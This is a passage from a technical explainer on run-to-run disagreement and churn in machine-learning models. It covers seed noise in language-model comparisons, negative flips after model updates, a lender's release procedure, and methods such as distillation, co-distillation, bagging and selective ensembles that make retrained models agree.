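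*ODP-Bench* (2025), a later comparison of methods for predicting performance on unfamiliar data, provides similar evidence. It found that calibration broke down on two collections of unfamiliar images, but ranking models by agreement still closely matched ranking them by accuracy (rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98). The match was closer on the collection with the worse calibration. Ranking models is easier than estimating their error rates, because agreement can be far too high for every model and still put them in the right order.

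The lender could reasonably treat a jump in churn as a warning that its models have become less accurate. But it should not take low churn as reassurance, because if a recession makes people default who would once have repaid, all its models may keep approving them.

### Seed noise in comparisons of language models

Developers also use test scores to compare training procedures, for example to decide whether a new dataset helps. If they run each procedure only once, the difference between the scores includes random variation from both runs.

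In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe being misled by variation between training seeds. They were fine-tuning language models to reason in Greek and had spent weeks interpreting differences between datasets and training schedules. Then they retrained one version of a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model with three seeds, changing nothing else, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 questions. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect they had measured, and they had to abandon five conclusions they had already written down. The one accuracy effect they kept, a 6.9-point difference between training recipes, is based on 15 separately trained models.

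Test-set noise cannot explain most of this spread. The three scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, while independent errors on 1,000 equally weighted questions can produce at most 1.6. That limit is approximate because the score averages three subjects. The low-scoring model really was worse. It dropped about 20 points on logic and failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. This pattern looks more like that of BERT-large, which has an occasional bad run, than that of a well-trained image network.

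To detect a true difference Δ between two procedures with 90% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

runs per procedure = 2 × (3.24 × σ/Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With σ = 4.4 points, Kirouane and Petrocheilos would have needed 11 runs of each procedure to confirm their largest single-run effect (6.3 points) and 40 for one of 3.2 points, which they could not afford. Three runs also say little about σ itself, whose 95% interval ran from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The formula applies to stable procedures too. With the 0.15 points of the 64-epoch image networks, detecting a difference of 0.1 points takes nearly 50 runs of each procedure.

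Smaller models can be just as unstable. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), ten fine-tunings of RoBERTa on one dataset averaged 69.7% accuracy with a standard deviation of 13.9 points. On another dataset, one of the ten runs identified no positive cases. Seeds also affect safety measurements. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five versions of each model and found that the harmfulness score of a small Llama model could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. The main finding still held, because fine-tuning made every model substantially more harmful than the one it started from. Detecting an effect that is large compared with the seed noise doesn't take many runs.

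*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which used three seeds, notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models takes so much compute. Training a language model from scratch takes far more, though *PolyPythias* (2025) did so fifty times with fairly small models and found that the larger ones consistently scored higher. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes a substitute that needs less compute, which is to measure how much the score moves between the last few saved versions of a single run. This captures short-term fluctuation but would probably miss a run like the one that scored 68.7, whose last few versions could all share the same fault.

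Rerunning the evaluation of a finished model takes even less compute, but it doesn't show how much a retrained model would differ. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) evaluated one vision-language model with three seeds and found standard deviations below 0.5 points on every task it measured, but those seeds had no effect on training. According to the benchmark's documentation, the choice of test questions is a larger source of uncertainty. Extra training runs don't remove that uncertainty either. Averaging 50 runs of each training procedure shows reliably which one does better on these questions, but a different set of questions might favour the other.

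### Harmless on average

The first version of Jordan's paper, in 2023, called the variance between runs "harmless and inevitable" in its title. "Harmless" is fair for average accuracy when training is stable and the new cases resemble the old ones, so a developer who wants one good CIFAR-10 network can train it just once. "Inevitable" holds only for procedures whose runs are class-wise calibrated, and linear models show that not all procedures meet that condition.

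Disagreement between runs matters even if accuracy is the only concern, because equally accurate runs can each be less accurate than a vote among many. For the 100 borrowers above, a single run makes 42 errors on average, while a large majority vote would predict repayment for all of them and make 30. Jordan found a similar gain in image networks trained without random crops and mirrorings, which averaged 87.5% accuracy alone and reached 91.2% as a large ensemble. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, also found a gain in language models trained on a small fixed amount of text. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than they predicted for a single model of any size.

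The variance can also harm the people whose cases the runs disagree about. Among the same 100 borrowers, the lender can expect 42 errors whichever run it deploys, so it has no reason to care about the seed. But each of the 70 borrowers who would repay has a 30% chance of being turned down, and which of them are turned down depends on the seed. In the 64-epoch experiment, true accuracy varied by about 0.03 points between seeds, while image 776 was classified correctly in 36% of the runs.

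## Judging an updated model case by case

The lender will eventually want to replace its deployed model with one trained on more records or with better features. Even if the new model is more accurate, it will be wrong about some borrowers whom the old model judged correctly, and the two accuracy figures don't show how many.

### Wins, losses and unnecessary churn

When the old and new models disagree about a case, the change is a win if the new model is right and a loss if the old one was. With two possible labels, every disagreement is one or the other, so

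accuracy gain = wins − losses

churn = wins + losses

In the earlier example from Cormier and colleagues, an update from 90% to 91% accuracy can involve 1% to 19% churn. One point of this is necessary churn, because the new model can't gain a point of accuracy without it. The rest is unnecessary churn, in which each win is offset by a loss, with at most 9 points of each.

Unnecessary churn makes an improvement more expensive to prove. A developer needs labels only for the differences, but the more of them cancel out, the more labels it takes to show that the new model is better. Cormier and colleagues calculate how many wins a developer needs to rule out luck at the usual 5% level:

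| Differences labelled | Wins needed | Losses allowed | True win-loss ratio that gives a 95% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 26.2 |
| 100 | 59 | 41 | 1.97 |
| 1,000 | 527 | 473 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 5,083 | 4,917 | 1.07 |

In the best case of the 90% to 91% example, every difference is a win and ten labels are enough. In the worst case, only 10 of every 19 differences are wins, and Cormier and colleagues estimate that the developer needs almost 1,000 labels. That estimate is optimistic, because the better model would still fail the test about half the time with 1,000 labels. It would win about 526 of the 1,000 differences on average, and passing requires 527. The developer needs about 3,900 labels for a 95% chance of passing.

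In their experiments, which simulated updates by adding training examples and features, similar gains in accuracy were much harder to confirm when churn was higher. On one dataset, a support vector machine (a standard type of classifier) improved from 94.6% to 95.1%, with a win-loss ratio of 1.70, which implies churn of roughly 2%. In that case, 100 labelled differences would have confirmed the improvement 82.5% of the time. On a dataset about the popularity of news articles, a random forest improved from 64.5% to 65.1%, with a win-loss ratio of 1.07, which implies churn of roughly 18%. There, 100 labels would have confirmed the improvement only 8.5% of the time.

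A fixed test set often contains too few cases on which the old and new models disagree. If a change to one feature alters 0.1% of predictions, the models will disagree on only about ten cases in a test set of 10,000. Practitioners therefore often run both models on a much larger number of unlabelled inputs and label only the cases where the predictions differ. Using fresh inputs each time also makes a developer who tries many changes less likely to pick one that merely suits a particular test set.

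### Negative flips

Most later work calls a loss a negative flip. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate for image classifiers:

negative flip rate = (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all cases)

The idea comes from software engineering, where a "regression" is an update that breaks something that used to work. This meaning is unrelated to regression models. With two labels, the rate equals churn minus the accuracy gain, divided by two, so in the 90% to 91% example it can range from 0 to 9%.

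When Yan and colleagues trained the image network ResNet-18 twice on ImageNet, the two models had almost the same error rate (30.2% and 30.3%), but 6.4% of the images were negative flips, which the first model classified correctly and the second did not. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 lowered the error rate by 4.4 points, but 4.9% of the images were still negative flips. The larger network must therefore have corrected ResNet-18's errors on about 9.3% of the images.

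*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) found the same in text classifiers. Upgrading from BERT-base to BERT-large raised accuracy at recognising duplicate questions by 0.35 points and caused 2.8% negative flips, eight times the gain. Across four tasks, changing only the random seed caused 2.3% to 4.2% negative flips, while upgrading to BERT-large caused 2.8% to 5.9%. Most of the flips in such an upgrade may therefore come from retraining rather than from the new design. A developer can check this by retraining the old model with a new seed and counting the flips.

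Changing the random seed also causes negative flips in models with more complicated outputs, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports a negative flip rate of at least 1.55% from a new seed. In some updates, about three in ten of the new model's errors were on cases that the old model had got right.

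### How flips harm users and other software

People who work with a model learn when to trust it. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who uses a 95% accurate model to predict which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a 98% accurate model that makes mistakes on elderly patients, but she still trusts its predictions for them.

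They tested the effect of such updates with an online game in which workers decided whether objects were defective. A worker could accept the AI's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or work out the correct answer for no reward. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a simple rule, such as misjudging every blue square. Accepting every answer earned nothing on average, so workers had to learn the rule to make money.

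After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. Workers earned more if the update only removed errors, but if it introduced new ones, they earned less than they would have with the old AI.

The payoffs explain why. A worker who knows the rule accepts 80 of every 100 answers and earns $3.20. In the worst case, all 15 of the new AI's errors would fall among the objects she was used to accepting, and the same habit would earn her only 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. Performance in the experiment stabilised again as workers learned the new rule.

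This kind of harm can occur only when people can learn to predict the model's errors. Flips caused by a new seed may be too scattered for people to have formed habits around them. They can still annoy users, for example when photo software starts to mislabel a familiar picture.

Flips can also disrupt other software. Yan and colleagues point out that a classifier is often part of a larger system, and that developers seldom update deployed models because a change can break the rest of the system. For instance, a lender's fraud checks may be tuned to the kind of applicant the old model approves.

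### Anticipating changes before the update exists

Before training an updated model, a lender can retrain its current one with different random seeds and flag the people whose predictions change. Watson-Daniels and colleagues tested how well these flags identify the people whose predictions change after later updates.

Researchers trained small neural networks on three tabular datasets and flagged every test case on which the models in the empirical Rashomon set disagreed. They then simulated a small update by increasing the training data from 95% of the full set to all of it, and a large update by increasing it from half to all. In these simulations, a changed prediction could correct an error or introduce one.

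| Dataset | Cases flagged | Predictions changed by small update | Share of these flagged | Predictions changed by large update | Share of these flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4.7% | 2.8% | 73% | 5.8% | 58% |
| Credit card default | 5.3% | 2.9% | 85% | 5.0% | 47% |
| Mortgages | 2.1% | 0.7% | 78% | 4.2% | 68% |

Flagging 5% of people at random would catch only about 5% of the changes, so this warning is useful. Small updates are probably easier to anticipate because changing 5% of the data mostly triggers the same instability as a new seed, while doubling the data also gives the model new information.

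Many of the flags are false alarms, however. The averages in the table imply that the small update changed the predictions of fewer than half of the flagged people, and of only about a quarter in the mortgage data. One of the mortgage figures is also hard to reconcile with the others. If 68% of the predictions that changed in the large update had been flagged, the flags would cover at least 2.9% or so of all cases, but only 2.1% were flagged.

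Watson-Daniels and colleagues repeated the test with a network designed to estimate its own uncertainty. It flagged 81% to 91% of the cases whose predictions changed in small updates and 44% to 67% in large ones. The figures for small updates may be higher partly because of how many cases this network flagged, which was 10% to 14% of the total.

The simulated updates were also simpler than most real ones. Both models learned from random samples of the same data, with the same features and design. If a recession changes who repays, or the lender adds a new source of data, the update could change even predictions that all the old reruns agreed on.

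### Flips between versions of language models

Developers often adapt a general language model to a task by training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. When a new version of the general model appears, they train a new adapter. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) measured the resulting negative flips for several families of open models. Here are some of the results on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column divides the negative flips by the number of cases the old model got right.

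| Update | Task | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Negative flips (share of all cases) | Share of old correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2 | HellaSwag | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% | 14% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | HellaSwag | 69.8% | 78.0% | 3.1% | 4% |
| Llama 1 to 2 | GSM8K | 24.5% | 33.1% | 8.5% | 35% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | GSM8K | 26.7% | 29.9% | 11.6% | 43% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5 | GSM8K | 3.4% | 30.0% | 2.0% | 59% |

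The negative flip rate depends heavily on the denominator. The last update has the lowest rate in the table, but only because Phi 1 solved so few problems. Of those it did solve, the new version failed on more than half. Papers use both denominators under the same name, so readers have to check which one a figure uses.

Echterhoff and colleagues also count cases where the new model replaces one wrong answer with another. These changes don't affect accuracy, but a user may have learned to work around the old mistake.

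Many language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) proposes asking each version the question several times and dividing the change in its success rate by the standard error of that change. A ratio above 1.96 counts as a real change. For example, if the old version is right in eight of ten attempts and the new one in five, the ratio is only about 1.5. About 5% of unchanged questions would still appear to have changed, or about 50 out of every 1,000.

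### Looking for signals that a case will flip

If developers could tell which answers an update was likely to make worse, they could send those cases to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signals that would identify these cases in five updates of Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They treated a sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, as a special case because the new model was so much stronger. They used two benchmarks each for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming, and had every model choose its most likely next word so that the answers were repeatable.

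On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the updated models missed 25% to 29% of the questions that the old models had answered correctly. Qwen3 scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen2.5, but it missed 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had got right. It correctly answered about 428 that Qwen2.5 had missed.

Sheng and Lu compared several signals:

- **Confidence** is the probability that a model gives its chosen option, or the average log-probability of the words it writes.
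- **Logit margin** is the gap between the raw scores of the two best options.
- **Output divergence** measures how far apart the two versions' probabilities are. For longer answers, a related signal, likelihood drift, compares how probable each version finds the same text.
- **Representation drift** measures how far the model's internal representation of the same text has moved.

They first predicted negative flips from the new model's confidence alone, then checked whether adding another signal helped. They scored each predictor by the probability that it ranks a random negative flip as riskier than a random case that stayed correct, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

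On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone scored 0.82 to 0.85. Adding the old model's logit margin hardly helped, and adding representation drift helped slightly in two updates and hurt in a third. Adding output divergence raised the score to nearly 1, but the test included only questions that the old model had got right, where any change of answer is a negative flip. Measuring how much the answer changed is therefore almost the same as measuring whether a negative flip occurred.

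On the harder of the two mathematics benchmarks, likelihood drift clearly helped in three of the five updates, raising the score by 0.06 to 0.08. For one Qwen update, it made no difference, but representation drift raised the score from 0.57 to about 0.70. Likelihood drift usually helped on the programming benchmarks, but one of those benchmarks had only 10 to 17 negative flips per update, too few to show which signal is best. Combining signals rarely beat the best single one.

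Sheng and Lu suggest that the form of the answer explains the pattern. A multiple-choice answer is a single choice, so confidence in it captures most of the risk, whereas a program can look fluent and probable throughout and still fail because of one line. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly, and it does not explain why the best signal also varied between updates on the same task.

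In practice, a developer usually doesn't know which answers the old model got right. Without that information, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because low confidence also flags questions that both versions get wrong. The score for output divergence fell to around 0.7, since a changed answer may now mean that the new model fixed an old mistake.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they report showed a clear gain, of 1.8 points on a programming benchmark, or three of 164 problems, and they had chosen the signal after seeing the results. The signals also require a model's internal values, which companies that sell access to closed models don't provide. For now, a developer has better reason to measure flips before release than to rely on catching them afterwards.

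### A release procedure

The test for wins and losses leads to a practical procedure. Suppose the lender wants to decide whether to release a new model:

1. It collects 100,000 recent applications that neither model has trained on. They don't need labels.
2. It runs both models and finds that they disagree on 8,000 applications, so churn is 8%.
3. It draws a random sample of 1,000 of these differences and obtains the correct labels.
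4. It counts 560 wins and 440 losses. This passes the test, which requires 527 wins. The estimated accuracy gain is 8% × (0.56 − 0.44), or about 1 point, and the estimated negative flip rate is 8% × 0.44, or 3.5%.
5. It repeats the count for each group of applicants that it has reason to worry about.
6. It compares the results with limits that it set in advance, and decides.

The third step is harder for a lender than for a developer who can pay someone to label photographs. A borrower may take years to repay, and the lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The lender can use old applications with known outcomes, but those cover only people it approved. When there are more than two possible labels, the models can disagree and both be wrong. The developer should leave those cases out of the win-loss test and report them separately.

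The fifth step guards against an update like the one that misled the doctor. Suppose 100 of the sampled differences concern applicants over 65, with 35 wins and 65 losses. The new model still passes overall, but it is worse for older applicants. For a small group, the lender may need to label extra differences, because a sample of ten would reveal harm only if at least nine were losses. If the lender checks many groups at the 5% level, it should also expect false alarms in about one in 20.

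Passing the test shows only that the new model is right more often. In this example, it corrects about 4,500 of the old model's 100,000 predictions and gets about 3,500 wrong that the old model got right. The lender may also care more about some errors than others, since approving someone who defaults can cost far more than rejecting someone who would have repaid. The lender can release the new model, keep the old one for applicants over 65, or warn its staff about the cases where the new model is worse. If retraining the old model with a new seed causes nearly as many new errors, the lender could try a training method that reduces churn, such as the adapter that Echterhoff and colleagues propose, before giving up the gain in accuracy.

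## Training models so that reruns agree

A lender that finds too many flips between its old and new models can train the new one to stay close to the old one. If it wants any two reruns to agree, including future ones, it has to make training less sensitive to chance or combine several runs into one model. It can also edit finished models where they conflict.

Fixing the random seed is the easiest and least effective measure. Reruns on identical data then agree if the hardware is also deterministic, but Black and Fredrikson found that removing a single record can bring the disagreement back.

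### Anchoring the new model to the old one

Cormier and colleagues replace the labels in the new training data with a mixture of the true labels and the old model's scores. Write the true label y as +1 for a borrower who repaid and −1 for one who defaulted, and let f(x) be the old model's score, whose sign gives its prediction. The new label is

α·f(x) + (1 − α)·y if the old model was right

ε·y if the old model was wrong

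The developer then fits a regression model to these numbers. Both parameters, α and ε, lie between 0 and 1. A higher α keeps the new model closer to the old one, and a lower ε weakens the correction of the old model's mistakes. With both at 0.5, a borrower who repaid and had an old score of 0.2 gets the label 0.6. A borrower who repaid but had an old score of −0.3 gets 0.5.

With those settings, churn fell by between 14% and 46% in all nine combinations of three datasets and three types of model, and accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. For a support vector machine on Twitter data, churn fell by 30%, and the chance of confirming the improvement with 100 labelled differences rose from 42% to 87%. For a random forest on the news data, churn fell by 31%, but most of the accuracy gain was lost too, so the improvement became harder to confirm.

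Cormier and colleagues also prepare the first model for updates not yet designed. They train 30 models in succession, each anchored to the one before, using a random 80% of the examples and leaving out a few features each time. They then train a final model on all the data. This reduced churn by 28% on average, compared with 25% for anchoring alone. In one test, accuracy dropped sharply once α exceeded 0.8.

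### Distillation as a limit on churn

Distillation trains one model on the probabilities of another, called the teacher. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) uses the old model as the teacher, weighting the true label by λ and the old model's probabilities by 1 − λ for every training case. (This is a different Jiang from the one who studied class-wise calibration.)

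They prove that this is equivalent to limiting churn directly. Suppose a developer wants the lowest loss among all models whose average divergence from the old model stays below some limit. The standard approach adds the divergence to the loss with a weight μ. For one input, let p be the true class probabilities, g the old model's and h the new model's. With the usual loss and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the total is, apart from a constant,

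−Σ (pᵢ + μgᵢ) log hᵢ

This is smallest when h = (p + μg)/(1 + μ). Setting λ = 1/(1 + μ) turns that into

h = λp + (1 − λ)g

which is also the best solution for the mixed labels. Each limit on churn therefore corresponds to some λ, which the developer finds by trial. The limit applies to probabilities, so it controls the number of changed labels only indirectly.

The formula also shows how anchoring preserves mistakes. Suppose some borrowers repay 70% of the time, but the old model gives them a 40% chance of repaying. With λ = 0.5, the new model's estimate is 55%, and the lender approves them. With λ = 0.25, it is 47.5%, and the lender keeps rejecting them.

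Unlike distillation, the 2016 rule ignores the old model's score wherever that model predicted the wrong outcome. This can make the new model's probabilities wrong even when the old model's were right. Suppose 60 of 100 identical borrowers repay and the old model correctly gives each a 60% chance. Distillation produces an average target of 60% for any λ. The 2016 rule's version for probabilities, with both parameters at 1, gives the 60 repayers a target of 60% and the 40 defaulters 0%, for an average of 36%. The new model would reject all 100. The distortion depends on the settings, since the average is 60% again with both parameters at 0.5.

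Jiang and colleagues trained an old model on 1,000 examples and a new one on those plus 1,000 more. They recorded the lowest churn that each method reached while staying at least as accurate as ordinary retraining. On CIFAR-10, churn was 52.0% with ordinary retraining, 45.8% with the relabelling rule and 29.1% with distillation. On the Adult income data, the figures were 6.3%, 6.6% and 4.4%. They chose each method's best setting from its test results, so the results are somewhat too favorable to every method that has settings to tune. When the old model had only 100 training examples, distillation was the best method in only about half of the comparisons on tabular and handwriting data, perhaps because such a weak model is a poor teacher.

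### Keeping both models in service

In *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023) train the new model without an anchor and keep the old one running beside it. Their simplest rule uses the new model's answer only when the new model is more confident than the old one. A stricter rule also compares each model's confidence in its final answer, averaged over training.

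Choosing between the old and new models' answers can't add negative flips. If the combination is wrong about someone the old model judged correctly, it must have used the new model's answer, so the new model alone would have made the same mistake. But the choice can undo some of the new model's corrections. Adam and colleagues prove that the simple rule never lowers accuracy if the models' confidence is perfectly calibrated, though real models are not perfectly calibrated.

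On CIFAR-10, the rate of negative flips was 6.4% with ordinary retraining, 4.4% with distillation and 2.0% with the stricter rule. Adding a small network that took both models' outputs and was trained to keep its own output close to the old model's reduced the rate to 0.6%. All three alternatives matched the accuracy of ordinary retraining.

Every prediction now requires running two models, which doubles the computation. The experiments covered only one update. By a second update, the deployed system would already be a pair of models, so protecting users from flips in the same way would require a third.

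### An adapter for language models

Running two large language models side by side is often too expensive. MUSCLE, a method by Echterhoff and colleagues, needs the old and new versions of a model during training but only the new one afterwards. It takes the adapter already trained for the new version and trains it further. For each word piece in the training text, it pulls the adapted model's probabilities towards the new version's if the adapted model predicts that piece correctly, and towards the old version's if it doesn't.

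For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, negative flips on HellaSwag fell from 10.3% to 6.1%, and accuracy rose from 72.9% to 79.5%. Some of the reduction must come from the higher accuracy, since a model with fewer errors has fewer chances to flip. But negative flips fell by 41%, while errors fell by only about a quarter.

The method did little when the new version was much better than the old one. From Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, negative flips on HellaSwag rose slightly. From Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, they hardly changed on the school mathematics problems, while accuracy fell from 30% to 27%. Phi 1 solved only 3% of those problems, so its answers were seldom worth imitating. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that the adapter could carry the old version's biases into the new one, but they did not test this.

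### Training two networks together

Anchoring needs an old model, whereas Bhojanapalli and colleagues try to make independent runs agree. They start from a bound showing that two models can disagree about a case only if the total difference between their class probabilities exceeds the smaller of their margins. A model's margin is the gap between its two highest probabilities. A developer can therefore try to widen the margins or bring the models' probabilities closer together.

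To widen the margins, they penalize entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many classes. To bring the probabilities together, they use co-distillation. They train two networks at once from different starting weights, penalize differences between their probabilities, and keep one of the two. They then repeat the whole process and measure churn between the networks they kept.

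| Method | Training cost | Churn, CIFAR-10 | Churn, CIFAR-100 | Churn, ImageNet | Accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1× | 5.7% | 26.8% | 15.2% | 76.0% |
| Entropy penalty | 1× | 5.6% | 26.6% | 14.9% | 76.4% |
| Distilling two networks into one | 3× | 4.5% | 18.9% | 12.9% | 75.8% |
| Co-distillation | 2× | 4.3% | 17.7% | 11.5% | 76.7% |
| Co-distillation and entropy penalty | 2× | 4.2% | 17.1% | 11.1% | 76.6% |

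The entropy penalty alone barely reduced churn, and even its small gains may be partly luck, because the table gives each method's results at the setting with the lowest churn. The penalty probably did little because it makes each run more confident in its own answer. If two runs give a borrower probabilities of 60% and 40%, pushing them to 90% and 10% widens both margins, but the runs still disagree. The penalty also made the probabilities less trustworthy. On ImageNet, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 3.7 to 6.2 points, while co-distillation lowered it to 2.4.

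Co-distillation doubles the computation needed for training but not for use. On CIFAR-100 it reduced errors by about an eighth and churn by a third, so higher accuracy explains only part of the drop in churn. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, also helped. On CIFAR-10 it lowered churn from 8.4% to 5.7% and raised accuracy by more than two points. It therefore makes sense to tune such ordinary settings before training a second network.

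Shamir, Lin and Coviello (2020), in *Smooth Activations and Reproducibility in Deep Networks*, change the units of the network instead. The usual unit, ReLU, outputs zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one. Its slope jumps at zero, so a tiny difference between two runs can abruptly change the next adjustment to the weights. Shamir and colleagues join the two pieces with a short curve and report a better trade-off between accuracy and agreement, without training a second model.

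### Averaging and voting

In the table of ten borrowers and five models, each model was right about eight people. A majority vote is right about nine. It corrects the errors on persons 2, 6, 7 and 8, because only a minority of the models were wrong about each of them. Its one error is rejecting person 1, who repaid, because three of the five models rejected that person.

Voting also makes reruns agree more, as long as the lender reruns the whole ensemble. Suppose 70% of all possible runs would approve someone. Two single runs disagree about that person 42% of the time, compared with 27% for two ensembles of five runs and 3% for two ensembles of 25. For someone whom 52% of runs would approve, two ensembles of 25 still disagree 49% of the time. The remaining churn is therefore mostly among people on whom the runs split almost evenly.

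Adding models to an ensemble brings diminishing returns. In an experiment by Adam and colleagues on classifying faces, an update produced 12.5% negative flips with single models, 7.1% with ensembles of three, 5.5% with seven and 5.0% with 17. The new ensemble was trained on more data than the old one, and voting can't remove the effect of that difference.

To reduce churn, an ensemble also has to average over whatever will differ at the next retraining. Prastalo and Jablonka compared two kinds of ensemble on their nine chemistry datasets, measuring churn between retrainings on different bootstraps. Averaging five networks that shared a bootstrap and differed only in seed changed churn by less than one percentage point on eight of the nine datasets. Bagging, which averages networks trained on different bootstraps, reduced churn by 40% to 54% with five networks, without reducing accuracy.

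Their own method, twin-bootstrap, combines bagging with co-distillation. It trains two networks together on different bootstrap samples, penalises differences between their probabilities, and averages their predictions at inference. On BACE, churn fell from 16.1% to 5.7%. Across the datasets, churn fell by a median of 65%, while accuracy dropped by an average of 0.7 points. Twin-bootstrap used less than half the computation of five-network bagging. On the eight datasets not used to tune it, it had lower churn than bagging on five and higher churn on three.

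The penalty's weight needs careful tuning. Prastalo and Jablonka used a weight of 300, the largest they tried that kept accuracy on BACE within two points of ordinary training. The same weight lowered accuracy by 26 points on an image network already trained on other data. When they repeated the selection for that network, they chose a weight of 10, which reduced churn without the large drop in accuracy.

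The study's design favours methods that use several bootstraps. A single bootstrap contains about 63% of the training set, while five together contain over 99% of it, so two bagged ensembles are trained on nearly the same molecules. Bagging would probably help less if a laboratory retrained on a newly collected set of molecules. More data of the same kind reduced churn on BACE only slightly, from 18.2% with 200 training molecules to 16.1% with 968.

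### One extra model as a warning

A lender that can't run an ensemble in production can still train one extra model on a bootstrap sample and review the people whose predictions change most. Prastalo and Jablonka ranked molecules this way and checked the ranking against the flips among ten retrainings. With one extra model, the top 30% of the ranking contained 48% to 83% of the flips, depending on the dataset. With all ten models, it contained 58% to 100%, but that is an upper bound because the same ten models supplied both the ranking and the flips.

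The usual alternative is to review the cases where a single model's probabilities have the highest entropy. The top tenth of cases ranked by disagreement between bootstraps contained 25% to 60% of the flips, while the top tenth ranked by entropy contained 21% to 47%. Disagreement did better on every dataset, by 1 to 13 points. Prastalo and Jablonka conclude that one extra retraining is enough to find the most fragile tenth of predictions. Since going from ten models to one lowered the share of flips caught by 10 to 24 points at the 30% mark, a lender should check on its own data that disagreement still finds more flips than entropy.

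### Abstaining when the vote is close

A majority vote gives an answer even when the models split three to two. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) let the ensemble abstain. For each case, they count the votes for the two most popular labels and calculate the probability that fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly. The ensemble answers only if this probability is at most a chosen level, usually 5%.

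| Models | Smallest majority that counts | Probability with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 6.3% even for 5–0 |
| 10 | 9–1 | 2.1% |
| 20 | 15–5 | 4.1% |

Five models can't pass at the 5% level even when they all agree, so the lender's ensemble would abstain on all ten people. If the lender raised the level to 7%, the ensemble would answer for the five people on whom all five models agree.

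For any case, the ensemble is guaranteed to have at most a 5% chance of giving an answer other than the most common one among all possible runs. Two ensembles contradict each other even less often. If runs split evenly about someone, an ensemble of ten answers only 2.1% of the time, and two such ensembles give opposite answers about once in 4,000 comparisons.

Black and colleagues compared 24 ensembles that could abstain and whose models differed in random seed. When each ensemble had ten models, no two ensembles gave conflicting answers on any test case in seven datasets. Among 24 single models, at least two disagreed about 8.7% of people in the Adult data and 57% in a small German credit dataset. The ten-model ensembles abstained on 4.3% of people in the Adult data and 29.1% in the German data. With 20 models, these rates fell to 2.4% and 16.5%.

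The zero disagreement applies only to cases that both ensembles answered. One ensemble can still abstain on a person when another gives an answer, and somebody has to decide the cases where an ensemble abstains. Cooper and colleagues use a related rule, under which the ensemble abstains when self-consistency is too low.

Black and colleagues also prove that two networks can label every case identically but respond to small changes in completely different ways at almost every input. In the German credit data, two single models shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features. An applicant rejected by both models could therefore get a different explanation from each. Averaging over an ensemble made the explanations more consistent as well.

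### Reconciling two models

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) argue in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that a substantial disagreement between two models can be used to improve one of them. Suppose that for a tenth of applicants, model A predicts a 70% chance of repayment and model B predicts 40%. The lender can't observe an individual applicant's probability of repayment but can observe the group's repayment rate. If 60% of the group repay, B's predictions are on average 20 points too low and A's are 10 points too high. The lender adds 20 points to B's predictions for this group, then looks for another group on which the models disagree.

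The process has to end because each correction lowers a model's error by at least a fixed amount. When two models differ by 30 points on average over a group, at least one is off by an average of 15 points or more. Correcting it lowers its mean squared error within the group by at least 0.15², or 0.0225. If the group is a tenth of the population, the model's overall error falls by at least 0.00225. A model that gives everyone a 50% chance has a squared error of 0.25, so if both models start no worse than that, there can be at most 222 such corrections. The lender doesn't need much more data than it would need to estimate the average outcome in one group of that size.

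Roth and colleagues conclude that if two equally accurate models disagree substantially, at least one of them can be improved. This is consistent with the earlier example of 100 points at four corners, where four linear classifiers tie, because a reconciled model need not be linear. Roth and colleagues attribute predictive multiplicity to restrictions on the type of model.

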